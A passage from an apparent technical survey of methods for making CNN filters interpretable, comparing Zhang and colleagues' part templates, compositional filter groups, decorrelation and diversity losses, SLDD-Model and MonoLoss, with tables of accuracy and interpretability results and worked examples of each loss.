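The first measure, part interpretability, checks whether a filter's active region overlaps a named part such as the head or torso. To find the active region, it takes the strongest 0.5% of the filter's activations over all positions and pictures and projects them back onto the pictures. A picture counts as a match if the overlap between the region and the part, divided by their combined area, is above 0.2. Two regions of equal size reach 0.2 when they share a third of each one's area. The filter's score is the share of matching pictures for its best part, and the network's score is the average over filters.

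In single-class tasks on VOC Part, the average rose from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16, from 0.348 to 0.654 for AlexNet, from 0.357 to 0.708 for VGG-M and from 0.257 to 0.390 for VGG-S. Among the 24 combinations of network and animal, the score fell only for VGG-S on sheep. In multi-class tasks, VGG-16 reached 0.897 or 0.938, depending on the classification loss. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the maps after the masks had removed any second region, which helps the modified networks.

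The second measure, location instability, is how much the distance between a filter's strongest activation and a landmark, such as the centre of the head, varies across pictures. It doesn't require the filter to match a named part. Each distance is divided by the picture's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of the result over the 100 pictures with the strongest activations, averaged over landmarks and filters. A filter that always responds to the left shoulder should activate most strongly at about the same distance from the head. In single-class tasks on VOC Part, VGG-16's instability fell from 0.139 to 0.096. On pictures with a diagonal of 500 pixels, that is a drop from about 70 pixels to 48.

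The measure ignores direction, so a filter whose peak moved around the head at a constant distance would seem perfectly stable relative to the head. Using two or three landmarks, as Zhang and colleagues do, makes this less likely to matter. They also note that the measure fails for animals like snakes, because the distance between head and tail changes as the animal moves.

### What the loss adds to the masks

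*Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), the extended version of the work, separates the effects of the three changes. The table gives the top layer's location instability in single-class tasks on VOC Part. Lower values are better.

| Network | Unmodified | Extra layer only | Extra layer and masks | Extra layer, masks and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.140 | 0.136 | 0.089 | 0.088 |
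| VGG-16 | 0.139 | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| VGG-M | 0.141 | 0.133 | 0.090 | 0.088 |
| VGG-S | 0.139 | 0.127 | 0.090 | 0.089 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the masks. The loss changes the result by at most 0.002, and makes it slightly worse in VGG-16. Masks don't move a map's strongest activation, so they must have lowered the instability by changing what the filters learned. A likely reason is that each filter can pass on only one region per picture, so cross-entropy alone trains it to put its strongest response somewhere useful.

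The extra layer matters more on some datasets than on others. For VGG-16 on birds, adding the layer without the masks or the loss lowered the instability from 0.137 to 0.097, and the full method lowered it only a little further, to 0.076.

The loss has a clearer effect in the lower of the two modified layers. There, VGG-16's instability on VOC Part was 0.139 with an ordinary layer, 0.134 with masks, and 0.126 with masks and the loss. On the 30 ImageNet animals, the three values were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118. The loss accounts for most of the improvement in this layer, but the total improvement is smaller than in the top layer.

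Location instability is calculated only from the strongest activation, so it doesn't detect the second peaks that the loss is meant to remove. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured purity, the share of a filter's activation that falls inside the positive area of its mask, before the mask is applied. On VOC Part, the loss raised purity from 0.370 to 0.566 in VGG-16, from 0.253 to 0.465 in VGG-M and from 0.217 to 0.406 in VGG-S. The results on the ImageNet animals were similar. Purity is close to what the loss optimises, so these gains mainly confirm that training worked. Even with the loss, 43% of the activation in VGG-16 was outside the positive area and still had to be removed by the masks.

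There is no such breakdown for part interpretability, the measure with the most impressive gains. Its rise from 0.495 to 0.770 could therefore have come mostly from the masks, as the improvement in location instability did.

### How specific the filters are to a class

The extended paper also compares each filter's highest activation on pictures of its own class with its highest activation on pictures of other classes, averaged over filters and pictures. It does this for two classification losses, the usual softmax loss and a logistic loss based on a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

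| Network and classification loss | Own class and others, masks only | Own class and others, masks and filter loss |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, logistic | 40.5 and 12.9 | 948.9 and 81.5 |
| VGG-16, softmax | 67.0 and 6.0 | 106.7 and 5.1 |
| VGG-M, logistic | 18.6 and 6.3 | 107.9 and 7.5 |
| VGG-M, softmax | 4.7 and 1.1 | 6.2 and 1.1 |
| VGG-S, logistic | 18.9 and 8.2 | 32.1 and 10.5 |
| VGG-S, softmax | 11.5 and 2.3 | 18.8 and 3.1 |

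The ratio of own-class to other-class response rose in all six cases, so the filters became more specific. But the response to other classes fell in only one case and rose in four. The term works mainly by strengthening the response to the preferred class, whereas the selectivity index works mostly by weakening responses to other classes. The term's effect is to be expected, because this loss rewards high peaks and doesn't reliably suppress strong responses to the wrong class.

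Single filters also became better detectors. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell birds from random pictures using only one filter's highest activation and the best possible threshold. Average accuracy across filters was 72.1% in an ordinary VGG-16 and 82.4% in the modified one. This addresses part of Gale and colleagues' complaint about highly selective units, though 82% is still far from reliable.

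The filters were spread unevenly across body parts. Zhang and colleagues labeled each filter's part by hand and found that 75% of the horse filters responded to the torso. Among the cat filters, 56% responded to the eyes and 33% to the nose and mouth. The loss treats each filter separately, so it doesn't discourage several filters from detecting the same part.

### Accuracy in both kinds of task

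Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 points in all 12 single-class comparisons and rose by 0.5 to 8.0 points in all 8 multi-class comparisons. The table gives the results on VOC Part, with softmax for the multi-class task.

| Network | One animal, ordinary | One animal, modified | Six animals, ordinary | Six animals, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 89.71% | 91.60% |
| VGG-M | 96.82% | 94.17% | 81.93% | 88.03% |
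| VGG-S | 97.74% | 95.47% | 78.15% | 86.13% |

VGG-16's error rate in the single-class task more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%. The filter loss is only part of the cause, since networks with the extra layer and masks but no filter loss also scored more than a point below the ordinary ones. The modified networks were also slightly easier to fool with adversarial changes.

The multi-class gains have the same problem in reverse, because the ordinary networks in this comparison lack the extra layer. The gains on the 30 ImageNet animals are also hard to interpret, because the reported accuracy averages 30 yes-or-no decisions per picture. A network that always answered no would get 29 of them right, or 96.7%. The ordinary VGG-M scored 96.73% and the ordinary VGG-S 96.98%, so by this measure they had hardly learned the task and were easy to beat.

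The gains with softmax on six animals are more convincing. In the 2017 preprint, Zhang and colleagues suggest that giving the filters clear meanings early in training makes later learning easier. This would explain the gains, but they didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why giving filters clear meanings early doesn't help in single-class tasks.

### Whether classes share parts

The extended paper states that the negative template relies on the assumption that different classes don't share object parts. The eyes of dogs and cats, for example, are assumed to look different enough in context to need separate filters. If the assumption is wrong, the target templates discourage the network from learning useful features. A wheel filter assigned to the car class would have the negative template as its target on every picture of a truck.

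Ordinary networks don't keep parts separate in this way. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) examined 16 object classes and found that, on average, only about 18 filters, or 7%, corresponded to parts of any particular class. Some of these filters responded to the same kind of part in several classes, such as wheels or legs. Others responded to different parts in different classes, including one that detected wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Splitting that last filter into one for each kind of part would make it easier to understand, but splitting a wheel filter into one for cars and one for trucks would only duplicate it.

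Duplicating filters for parts that classes share does little harm when there are plenty of filters. With 512 filters in the top layer, six animals could have about 85 each, and accuracy rose even though all six have eyes, legs and a torso. With 30 classes, each would have only about 17. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may fall with many classes, but they tested no more than 30.

The activation figures average over all the other classes, so they don't show whether the filters separate similar parts. A cat filter that responded to dogs' eyes but to nothing on horses, cows, sheep or birds could still have a low average. Testing the assumption directly would require measuring each filter's response to each class and where it occurs. The 2017 preprint lists filters for parts shared by several classes as future work.

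### One object per picture

The templates also assume that each picture contains a single object. If there are two cats, their heads produce two peaks, and the mask deletes the weaker one unless it is close to the other. *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) gives an example of a filter that responded to the chest of only one of two cats. This is only one picture, but it is what the design would predict. The assumption is harmless for the cropped animals that Zhang and colleagues used in their single-class tasks, but much less safe for street scenes or group photographs.

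The extended paper also notes that the loss suits only late layers, and that even there it keeps filters from representing textures. A filter for zebra stripes or grass should respond in many places at once, which the templates penalise.

Despite these limits, part filters make it possible to explain a prediction in terms of object parts. *FICNN* (2023), a framework for interpreting convolutional networks, describes a follow-up that uses a decision tree for each class to show how much different groups of part filters contribute to a prediction.

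### Groups of filters instead of templates

*Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Shen, Wei and colleagues, replaces the templates with a comparison between filters. Instead of requiring a compact peak, it sorts the filters into K groups and trains the filters in each group to respond in the same places. A group can then represent a part of any shape, or a region such as the sky. The similarity of two filters is the correlation between their feature maps over all pictures, plus 1 to avoid negative values. The added term is

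group loss = −Σ_k (similarity within group k / similarity of group k to all filters)

The sums include each filter's similarity to itself. Suppose four filters form two groups of two. If all four are uncorrelated, the similarities within a group sum to 6 and those between the group and all filters sum to 10, so the loss is −2 × 6/10 = −1.20. If the two filters in each group respond identically and are uncorrelated with the other group, the loss is −2 × 8/12 = −1.33. If all four respond identically, it rises to −1.00. The term therefore rewards filters for responding identically to others in their group and differently from those in the other group.

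After each pass through the training pictures, a standard clustering method regroups the filters by their current similarities. Shen and colleagues used 5 groups for most single-class tasks, and 16 for multi-class tasks and for CelebA, one of their two face datasets, where the filters usually learned finer details. With several classes, they add another term that makes the groups' average activations similar for pictures of the same class and different for pictures of different classes. This pushes each group to respond to only a few classes, which aren't chosen in advance.

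To evaluate how consistent the filters were, Shen and colleagues measured how much of each filter's active region fell on each part and computed the entropy of those shares. A region that is 80% head and 20% background has an entropy of 0.50 nats, while an even split has 0.69. Because larger regions tend to have higher entropy, the researchers compared networks at the same diversity, which is the share of pixels covered by at least a fifth of the filters. At equal diversity, the compositional filters were more consistent than ordinary filters or those of Zhang and colleagues, which sometimes covered too little of the picture to reach high diversity.

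By this measure, ordinary filters were hardly more consistent than feature maps shuffled at random between pictures. Zhang and colleagues reported a much more favorable result for an ordinary VGG-16, a part interpretability of 0.495. But part interpretability keeps only the strongest 0.5% of activations and counts a loose match as a success, so it can miss much of a filter's other activity.

The successor generally lost less accuracy in single-class tasks. These are the results on VOC Part:

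| Network | Ordinary | Templates and masks | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 98.66% | 95.39% | 97.12% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.77% | 93.30% | 96.90% |
| DenseNet-121 | 98.29% | 96.55% | 97.52% |

The results for ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 extend the tests of the original method to networks with shortcuts. In DenseNet-121, each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones. ResNet-18 lost 4.5 points, more than any network in the original experiments. The VGG-16 figure for templates and masks matches the 2018 figure, but Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to their own VGG-16, so the results in this row may not be directly comparable.

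The advantage disappeared in the multi-class task, where the compositional version lowered VGG-16's accuracy from 89.71% to 87.51%, while the templates and masks raised it to 91.60%. The compositional version also lowered accuracy in VGG-13 and the larger DenseNet-161, and raised it only in DenseNet-121, by half a percentage point.

Quanshi Zhang co-wrote both papers, so the second isn't an independent test of the first. In a comparison by Guo and colleagues, who worked on neither paper, the compositional method had the lowest mutual information score on all three datasets. A method can score low even if its filters respond to consistent regions. For example, a filter that always responds to the sky may carry little information about whether the picture shows a bird or an aeroplane.

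## Making filters differ from one another without naming classes

Shen and colleagues' group loss trains groups of filters to respond differently from each other without specifying what each group should detect. Diversity terms do the same for single filters. They compare filters only with one another, so nobody has to assign filters to classes. They may compare the filters' weights, how strongly the filters respond to each picture, or where in the picture they respond.

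### Perpendicular weights

An orthogonality penalty compares the weights alone:

penalty = Σ over pairs of filters |cosine similarity of their weights|

An orthogonality penalty is zero when all the filters are perpendicular to each other. Two filters with weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) add 0.6 to it. Liang and colleagues' gated networks had nearly perpendicular filters for different classes without any such penalty.

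*Robust Image Classification via Using Multiple Diversity Losses* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that Novotny, Larlus and Vedaldi proposed in 2017. This version computes the cosine similarity separately at each position of the filter and sums the results before taking the absolute value.

A layer can't have more mutually perpendicular filters than each filter has weights. Fang and colleagues applied the penalty to the first layer of VGG16, which has 64 filters with 27 weights each (3 by 3 positions for each of three colours). At most 27 of these filters can be perpendicular to each other, so the penalty can't reach zero there.

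Perpendicular filters can also respond identically. If the two values in each patch are equal, as in (2, 2) or (0.5, 0.5), a filter with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) always have the same activation. The penalty doesn't reflect this because it is calculated without using the pictures.

Fang and colleagues found that the penalty raised VGG16's accuracy from 56.25% to 59.18% on CIFAR-10 pictures with blocks of random noise. For LeNet5, a small early network trained on clean handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy on digits with noisy backgrounds from 68.91% to 71.25% but hardly changed accuracy on rotated digits. A stricter version, which also compares the weights inside each filter, lowered accuracy on noisy backgrounds to 47.03%. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the best combination of penalties depends on the dataset and the layer. Their only evidence about interpretability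 is a pair of heat maps for two digits from the first layer, where class-specific filters would be unlikely anyway.

### Uncorrelated activations

Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, compare activations instead. Their term, DeCov, is

C_ij = average over the minibatch of (h_i − μ_i) × (h_j − μ_j)

DeCov loss = ½ × Σ_{i≠j} C_ij²

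where h_i is the activation of filter i on one picture and μ_i is its average over the minibatch. C_ij is the covariance of the two filters. It is positive if they tend to be above their averages on the same pictures, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if there is no linear relation between them.

The gradient for filter i on one picture is proportional to

Σ_{j≠i} C_ij × (h_j − μ_j)

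Suppose filters 1 and 2 have a covariance of 0.5, and filter 2's response to a picture of a cat is 2 above its average. Filter 2 then contributes 0.5 × 2 = 1 to filter 1's gradient, so training weakens filter 1's response to that picture. If filter 2's response were average, it would contribute nothing. Cogswell and colleagues conclude that highly specialised features, such as a detector for cats' ears, should mostly not affect each other, because their responses stay near average on most pictures.

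Covariance depends on the size of the activations, unlike correlation, which is the covariance divided by both filters' standard deviations. Halving every activation divides the DeCov loss by 16, so a network can lower the loss to some extent by shrinking a layer's activations and enlarging the next layer's weights. Cogswell and colleagues checked whether DeCov was merely acting like an ordinary penalty on large weights, and found that such a penalty alone gave almost no improvement.

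DeCov is designed to reduce overfitting, in which a network does much better on training pictures than on new ones. The table gives accuracy on new pictures for three networks, with and without dropout.

| Dataset and network | Neither | Dropout | DeCov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 75.24% | 77.45% | 79.72% | 79.75% |
| CIFAR-100, same design | 38.52% | 43.55% | 40.34% | 45.10% |
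| ImageNet, Lin and colleagues' design | 58.67% | 58.95% | 58.85% | 59.08% |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov cut the gap between training and test accuracy from 24.8 to 9.1 points. It was less helpful for AlexNet on ImageNet, where dropout alone usually gave the best accuracy. Fine-tuning with DeCov did not improve ImageNet networks already trained with dropout, and sometimes made them slightly worse.

Cogswell and colleagues showed the effect of decorrelation more directly by training a network to name two handwritten digits placed side by side. In the training pictures, a left digit below 5 always appeared with a right digit of 5 or above. The test pictures had no such pattern, so a network that used the left digit as a clue to the right one would make mistakes. DeCov raised accuracy by 1.2 points on the right digit and 0.8 on the left, so it helped more where the misleading clue was stronger.

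None of these experiments measured what individual filters responded to, and most applied the term to fully connected layers. Cogswell and colleagues applied it to the pooled maps in Lin and colleagues' network. Those maps are the class scores, so the term affected the filters in earlier layers only indirectly.

### Different does not mean class-specific

Suppose a dataset has four equally common classes, A, B, C and D, and a filter's activation is 1 if it fires and 0 if it doesn't. One filter fires on A and B, and another fires on A and C. Each fires on half of the pictures, and they fire together only on class A, which is a quarter of the pictures. Two independent filters would fire together equally often (½ × ½), so the covariance is zero. A third filter that fires on A and D is uncorrelated with both. The DeCov loss for these three filters is as low as possible, although each of them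 fires on two classes.

Filters that each fire on exactly one class do slightly worse. With C classes, each such filter has an average activation of 1/C, and two filters for different classes never fire together. Therefore

covariance = 0 − (1/C)² = −1/C²

variance = 1/C − (1/C)² = (C − 1)/C²

correlation = −1/(C − 1)

The correlation between two filters that each respond only to their own class is −0.33 with four classes, −0.11 with ten and −0.001 with 1,000. A penalty on squared correlations therefore works slightly against perfect specialisation, as the table shows for three filters and four classes.

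| What the three filters fire on | Correlation of each pair | Sum of squared correlations | DeCov loss | Mean selectivity index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, A and C, A and D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A, B, C | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0.012 | 1 |
| A, A, A | 1 | 3 | 0.105 | 1 |

Penalising only positive correlations would remove the one-class filters' disadvantage, but the mixed filters would still have a perfect score, so the term would do nothing to separate their classes.

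The conflict is sharper when a layer has several filters per class. Two filters that fire on every picture of the same class, and on no others, have a correlation of 1. If filters respond only to the class of a picture, at most C − 1 of them can be mutually uncorrelated, not counting filters whose activation never changes. The mixed filters in the table reach this limit for four classes. A layer with 64 filters and ten classes can therefore have a low correlation penalty only if many of its filters respond to features that vary within a class, such as pose or background. This may improve accuracy, but it conflicts with the goal of having, for example, six filters that respond only to cats.

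In the last row of the table, all three filters detect class A. The selectivity index has its best possible value there, but the correlation penalty is at its highest. A diversity term can therefore discourage duplicate filters if another term makes the filters class-specific.

### Separate places in the picture

Two filters can also differ by responding to different parts of the same picture. Novotny and colleagues' second penalty sums the squared cosine similarity between the feature maps of every pair of filters. A pair adds nothing to the penalty if no position activates both filters.

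They also proposed blurring the maps before comparing them, which pushes the filters further apart. Suppose two filters respond at neighbouring positions, with maps of (0, 3, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 0), so their cosine similarity is 0. If blurring keeps half of each activation in place and moves a quarter to each side, the maps become (0.75, 1.5, 0.75, 0) and (0, 0.75, 1.5, 0.75), and their similarity rises to 0.67. The penalty now falls only if the peaks move further apart.

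Fang and colleagues tested variants of this penalty on their own. Accuracy on the noisy CIFAR-10 pictures hardly changed, rising from 56.25% to at most 56.59%. But one variant raised LeNet5's accuracy on digits with noisy backgrounds from 68.91% to 74.69%, a larger gain than the penalty on weights gave. This variant compares the maps of all the pictures in a minibatch, so it also penalises a filter for responding in the same place on two different pictures. That makes it a poor fit for part detectors, since a head is often in roughly the same place in different pictures.

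The region-spreading part of Mutual-Channel Loss separates only the filters within each class's group. Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn (2023), in *Take 5*, adapt it to all the filters in the last layer at once and drop the groups. For filter l at position p, their feature diversity loss first computes

v_l(p) = (share of filter l's map at p) × (f_l / highest f) × (|w_l| / length of w)

The share comes from a softmax over positions, as in Mutual-Channel Loss. The pooled activation of filter l is f_l, and w is the list of final weights for the predicted class. The total loss is then

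total loss = cross-entropy − β × Σ_p max_l v_l(p)

Suppose only two filters count towards the predicted class, with equal activations and equal weights, so the last factor is 0.71 for each. If both maps have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the sum over positions is 0.71. If the second filter peaks at a different position, the sum rises to 0.71 × 1.6 = 1.13, and the total loss falls.

Because of the two scaling factors, filters that are hardly active or that the predicted class doesn't use have almost no effect on the term. An example is a filter for car wheels when the picture shows a cat. Mutual-Channel Loss, in contrast, pushes such a filter to respond to some patch of background.

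### Diverse features with a sparse final layer

Norrenbrock and colleagues use the diversity loss as the first step in building the SLDD-Model (for "sparse low-dimensional decision"), a classifier whose decisions a person can follow. They train an ordinary network with it, then select 50 of the network's 2,048 pooled features, adding one at a time and choosing the feature whose weights are most important for the classes. They then fit a new final layer with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which sets most of them to zero. From a series of solutions, they take one with an average of at most five non-zero weights per class. Finally, they freeze this layer and fine-tune the rest of the network.

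The table shows ResNet50's accuracy on the three earlier fine-grained datasets and on NABirds, a larger dataset with 555 bird categories. Each figure is an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Full final layer, no diversity loss | Full final layer, diversity loss | 50 features, no diversity loss | 50 features, diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 86.6% | 86.6% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Aircraft | 90.0% | 91.4% | 88.1% | 90.1% |
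| Cars | 93.2% | 93.6% | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| NABirds | 84.2% | 84.4% | 80.7% | 81.7% |

The diversity loss helped more when each class could use only a few features, because a class that relies on five features loses much of its information if two of them are the same. With the diversity loss, cutting the number of features from 2,048 to 50 lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.7 points. The drop was larger on ImageNet. A standard pretrained ResNet50 had 76.1% accuracy, and the model built from it, using five features per class, reached 76.7% with all 2,048 features available and 72.8% with 50.

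These features are deliberately not class-specific. With 200 bird species, five features per species and 50 features in total, each feature counts towards about 20 species on average. Norrenbrock and colleagues object that class-specific filters are unworkable when there are more classes than features. They also argue that it is unclear whether such a filter has detected something simpler than the class. Knowing that a filter for needle-shaped bills responded explains a prediction of hummingbird much better than knowing that a filter for hummingbirds did. This second objection carries less weight against methods that tie each filter to a part of one class, since a filter for a hummingbird's bill still gives a reason for the prediction.

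The diversity loss reduced specialisation. When the sparse layer could choose from all 2,048 features, the models used 912 of them without the loss and 719 with it, so more classes shared the same features. Many features were still used for only one class.

Norrenbrock and colleagues measured more than accuracy, but they give little evidence about what the features mean. Their diversity score is the same sum of highest shares, without the scaling factors, for the five features with the highest weights for the predicted class. Divided by five, it ranges from 20% to 100%. For the 50-feature model on birds, it rose from 46.5% to 72.6%. The score is close to what the loss optimises, so the increase mostly confirms that training worked.

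They also compared one example model's features with labelled bird attributes by measuring how much higher each feature was when an attribute was present. Some features matched a colour or a bill shape, while others matched no attribute. The feature for needle-shaped bills had a non-zero weight for all four species that commonly have one. The paper gives no count of understandable features and no comparison with an ordinary network.

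*Q-SENN* (2023), a successor to the SLDD-Model, also quantises the sparse weights (restricts them to a few allowed values) and optimises them over several rounds. It reports improvements over the SLDD-Model on all its criteria for a self-explaining network.

### Grouping filters without classes

*Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs* (Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues, 2021) divides the filters of every layer into equal groups before training, without assigning the groups to classes. Each group is meant to represent one visual concept, such as an object or a colour. The groups stay fixed during training, whereas Shen and colleagues regroup their filters as training proceeds.

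An S-shaped curve first turns each activation into a value between 0 and 1, which gives a soft map ψ of where the filter is active. The group activation loss then penalises the distance between the maps of filters in the same group:

distance = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ / (‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖)

Here ‖ ‖ means the sum of absolute values. If one filter is fully active at positions 1 to 3 and another at positions 2 to 4, each map sums to 3 and their difference sums to 2. The distance is 4/8 = 0.5, which is 1 minus the fraction of their combined area that overlaps.

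A spatial loss keeps each filter's activity close together by penalising its average distance from the centre of activity. The remaining term is a block norm, which replaces the usual penalty on large weights:

block norm = Σ over groups √(sum of the group's squared weights)

Because of the square root, the pull towards zero doesn't weaken as a group's weights get smaller, so groups that contribute little can shrink to almost nothing, leaving a few dominant ones.

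The block norm is meant to stop several groups from learning the same concept, but nothing compares the groups with each other. If every filter in a layer responded in the same place, the group activation loss would be zero. So concept groups make the filters within a group similar more directly than they make the groups different from one another.

Varshneya and colleagues did measure interpretability, using Network Dissection, which compares the regions where each filter is active with the objects, parts, colours and other concepts that people have outlined in pictures. The table shows the number of different concepts that filters detected in each layer, summed over the layers examined. Places365 is a dataset of 365 kinds of scenes.

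| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Block norm only | All three terms | Change in accuracy, all terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places365, AlexNet | 130 | 173 | 185 | −0.68 points |
| Places365, AlexNet with batch normalisation | 148 | 157 | 166 | −0.86 points |
| Places365, VGG16 | 315 | | 332 | 0 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 136 | 137 | 141 | −1.21 points |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 259 | | 266 | −1.24 points |

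The number of concepts rose in every case, but only AlexNet on Places365 gained many, and 43 of its 55 additional concepts came from the block norm alone. The ordinary networks were downloaded already trained, so some of the difference may come from other details of training. The paper states that accuracy fell by less than one point in each case, but this is not true of the two ImageNet networks.

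An experiment with artificial pictures tests more clearly whether filters can learn concepts that aren't in the labels. Each picture contained two shapes in one of three colours and was labelled only by whether a square was present. There were 15 possible concepts, counting the colours, the shapes and their combinations. The second layer of an ordinary network detected 10 of them, while the network with all three terms detected 14. Detecting more concepts is useful for representing the picture more completely, but it isn't evidence of class-specific filters, since the extra concepts mattered little or not at all for the classification.

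### Rewarding filters for responding to similar pictures

Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, reward a unit if the pictures that activate it resemble each other. They use a measure called MonoScore, which Pach and colleagues introduced in 2025. A separate, frozen network turns each picture n into a list of numbers h_n of length 1, and the similarity of two pictures is the cosine similarity of their lists. The unit's activations are rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. With a_n as the rescaled activation on picture n,

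MonoScore = Σ_{n<m} a_n a_m × similarity(n, m) / Σ_{n<m} a_n a_m

This score is the average similarity of all pairs of pictures, with more weight on pairs in which both pictures activate the unit strongly. Suppose two cat pictures have a similarity of 0.9, and a truck picture has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. A unit with an activation of 1 for each cat and 0 for the truck has a score of 0.9. If its activation for the truck is 0.5 instead, the score falls to (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55.

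Comparing every pair takes too long for training, because doubling the number of pictures roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues avoid this by keeping three running totals for each unit:

u = Σ a_n, v = Σ a_n², w = Σ a_n h_n

MonoScore = (‖w‖² − v) / (u² − v)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared entries of w. Squaring a sum produces the product of each pair twice and each item multiplied by itself once. Subtracting v removes the items multiplied by themselves, and the factor of 2 cancels in the division. For the unit that also responds to the truck, u is 2.5, v is 2.25 and ‖w‖² is 4.45, so the score is 2.2/4 = 0.55, as before. With 65,536 pictures, the calculation took 1.2 seconds instead of 25 minutes.

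The added term, MonoLoss, is 1 minus the average MonoScore of the active units, calculated on each minibatch. It uses no class labels, but it depends on the frozen network's measure of similarity, as Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues acknowledge. A unit that responds to both cats and dogs will score fairly high if that network places the two close together. A unit that responds to the colour red may score low even if it is perfectly consistent, because red birds and red cars otherwise differ.

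MonoLoss isn't a diversity term either. It scores each unit separately, so it would be just as low if every unit detected polar bears.

### What MonoLoss did

Most of the tests used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a trained network's output from a longer list of units, only a few of which are active for any one picture. It leaves the original network unchanged. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained four types, each with 8,192 units, on the outputs of three image networks, using two datasets.

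MonoScore rose in 23 of the 24 combinations. On ImageNet, the MonoScore of one type of autoencoder on a vision transformer rose from 0.245 to 0.646, while the share of variation in the transformer's output that the autoencoder could reconstruct fell from 0.787 to 0.763. Class purity, the share of the pictures activating a unit that belong to its most common class, rose in all 12 combinations tested, with the largest rise from 0.152 to 0.723. But purity doesn't measure how many pictures of the class a unit misses, which was half of Gale and colleagues' complaint about the butterfly unit. Giving MonoLoss a high weight could also leave units useless. In one series of tests, nearly 40% of units ended with a score of zero at the highest weight.

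Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues also applied MonoLoss to two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the image encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. When they applied it directly to the last layer, the network overfitted to a fixed set of pictures that kept the score high. They therefore added a linear layer just before the class scores and applied MonoLoss to its outputs rather than to the existing filters.

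The gains in accuracy were less consistent than the paper describes. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's accuracy was 80.34% without the term and 80.29%, 80.25%, 80.31% and 80.93% at four increasing weights of the term, so only the highest weight helped. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the best of the four weights raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points. The similarities came from a frozen CLIP network, so ResNet-50 may also have gained from what CLIP had learned about the pictures.

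For the classifiers, the evidence on interpretability is example pictures rather than scores. In one comparison, a unit in the network trained without MonoLoss was active on 2,837 pictures of mixed content. The unit with the same rank in the network trained with MonoLoss was active on only 73 pictures, which mostly showed the same class.

### Changing the learning rule

Another approach, Hebbian learning, strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together, without using gradients from the class scores. *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) takes its name from this rule but still uses gradient descent on a loss. It adds a term that penalises the squared difference between a filter's average activation and its average weight. A later training phase uses class labels to pull images of the same class together and push different classes apart. ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10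 rose from 88.7% to 93.7%, and the number of filters in its last block that matched a labelled texture rose from 74 to 314 out of 512. The accuracy results cover only the full method, so they don't separate the effect of the Hebbian term from that of the labels and the longer training. The Hebbian term also never compares one filter with another, so many of the 314 filters could be detecting the same texture.

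## Choosing the layer, the strength of the term and the timing

Anyone who adds a term to the loss also has to choose which layers it acts on, how heavily to weight it and when in training to start it. The published accuracy results don't seem to offer much guidance, because they range from clear gains to a drop of more than 25 points.

### Why the accuracy results conflict

The table compares three approaches. Leavitt and Morcos applied their selectivity term to all hidden convolutional layers, while Liang and colleagues attached their gate matrix to only the last convolutional layer. Zhang and colleagues applied their part loss to the top two convolutional layers and also used masks and an extra layer.

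| Added term | Network and dataset | Classes | Starting weights | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity reward, α = 5 | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | Random | About −27 |
| Selectivity penalty, α = −1 | ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 200 | Random | +2.0 |
| Selectivity reward, α = 0.7 | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Random | About −5 |
| Gate | ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Random | +0.2 |
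| Gate | ResNet18, ImageNet | 1,000 | Random | −1.9 |
| Gate | ResNet152, six animals | 6 | ImageNet | +0.7 |
| Part loss | VGG-16, six animals | 6 | ImageNet | +1.9 |
| Part loss | VGG-16, one animal against other pictures | 2 | ImageNet | −3.3 |

The methods that act only near the top did much less harm, but rewarding selectivity in only the last three layers also lowered accuracy, even at the weakest setting. Leavitt and Morcos didn't test the last layer by itself, so the choice of layer may still explain part of the difference.

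The two ResNet20 results come closest to a controlled comparison. Both groups trained the same network on the same ten classes from random weights, for 200 epochs, with minibatches of 256 and an initial learning rate of 0.1. One lost about five points and the other lost none. Dataset size, pretraining and the number of filters were the same or nearly the same, so they can't explain the difference.

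The other rows also give little evidence that dataset size explains whether accuracy rises or falls. The gated network gained slightly on six animal classes with about 600 training pictures each (3,644 in total), but lost accuracy on ImageNet with more than twice as many per class. Pretraining doesn't determine the direction either. All the networks with the part loss started from ImageNet weights, yet they lost accuracy in single-class tasks and gained it in multi-class ones.

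The gated ResNet20 kept its accuracy even though its bound left no room for classes to share filters. On ImageNet the bound allowed a great deal of sharing, but accuracy still fell. Sharing may matter only when there are too few filters for each class to have its own, and even then the network has to make use of it.

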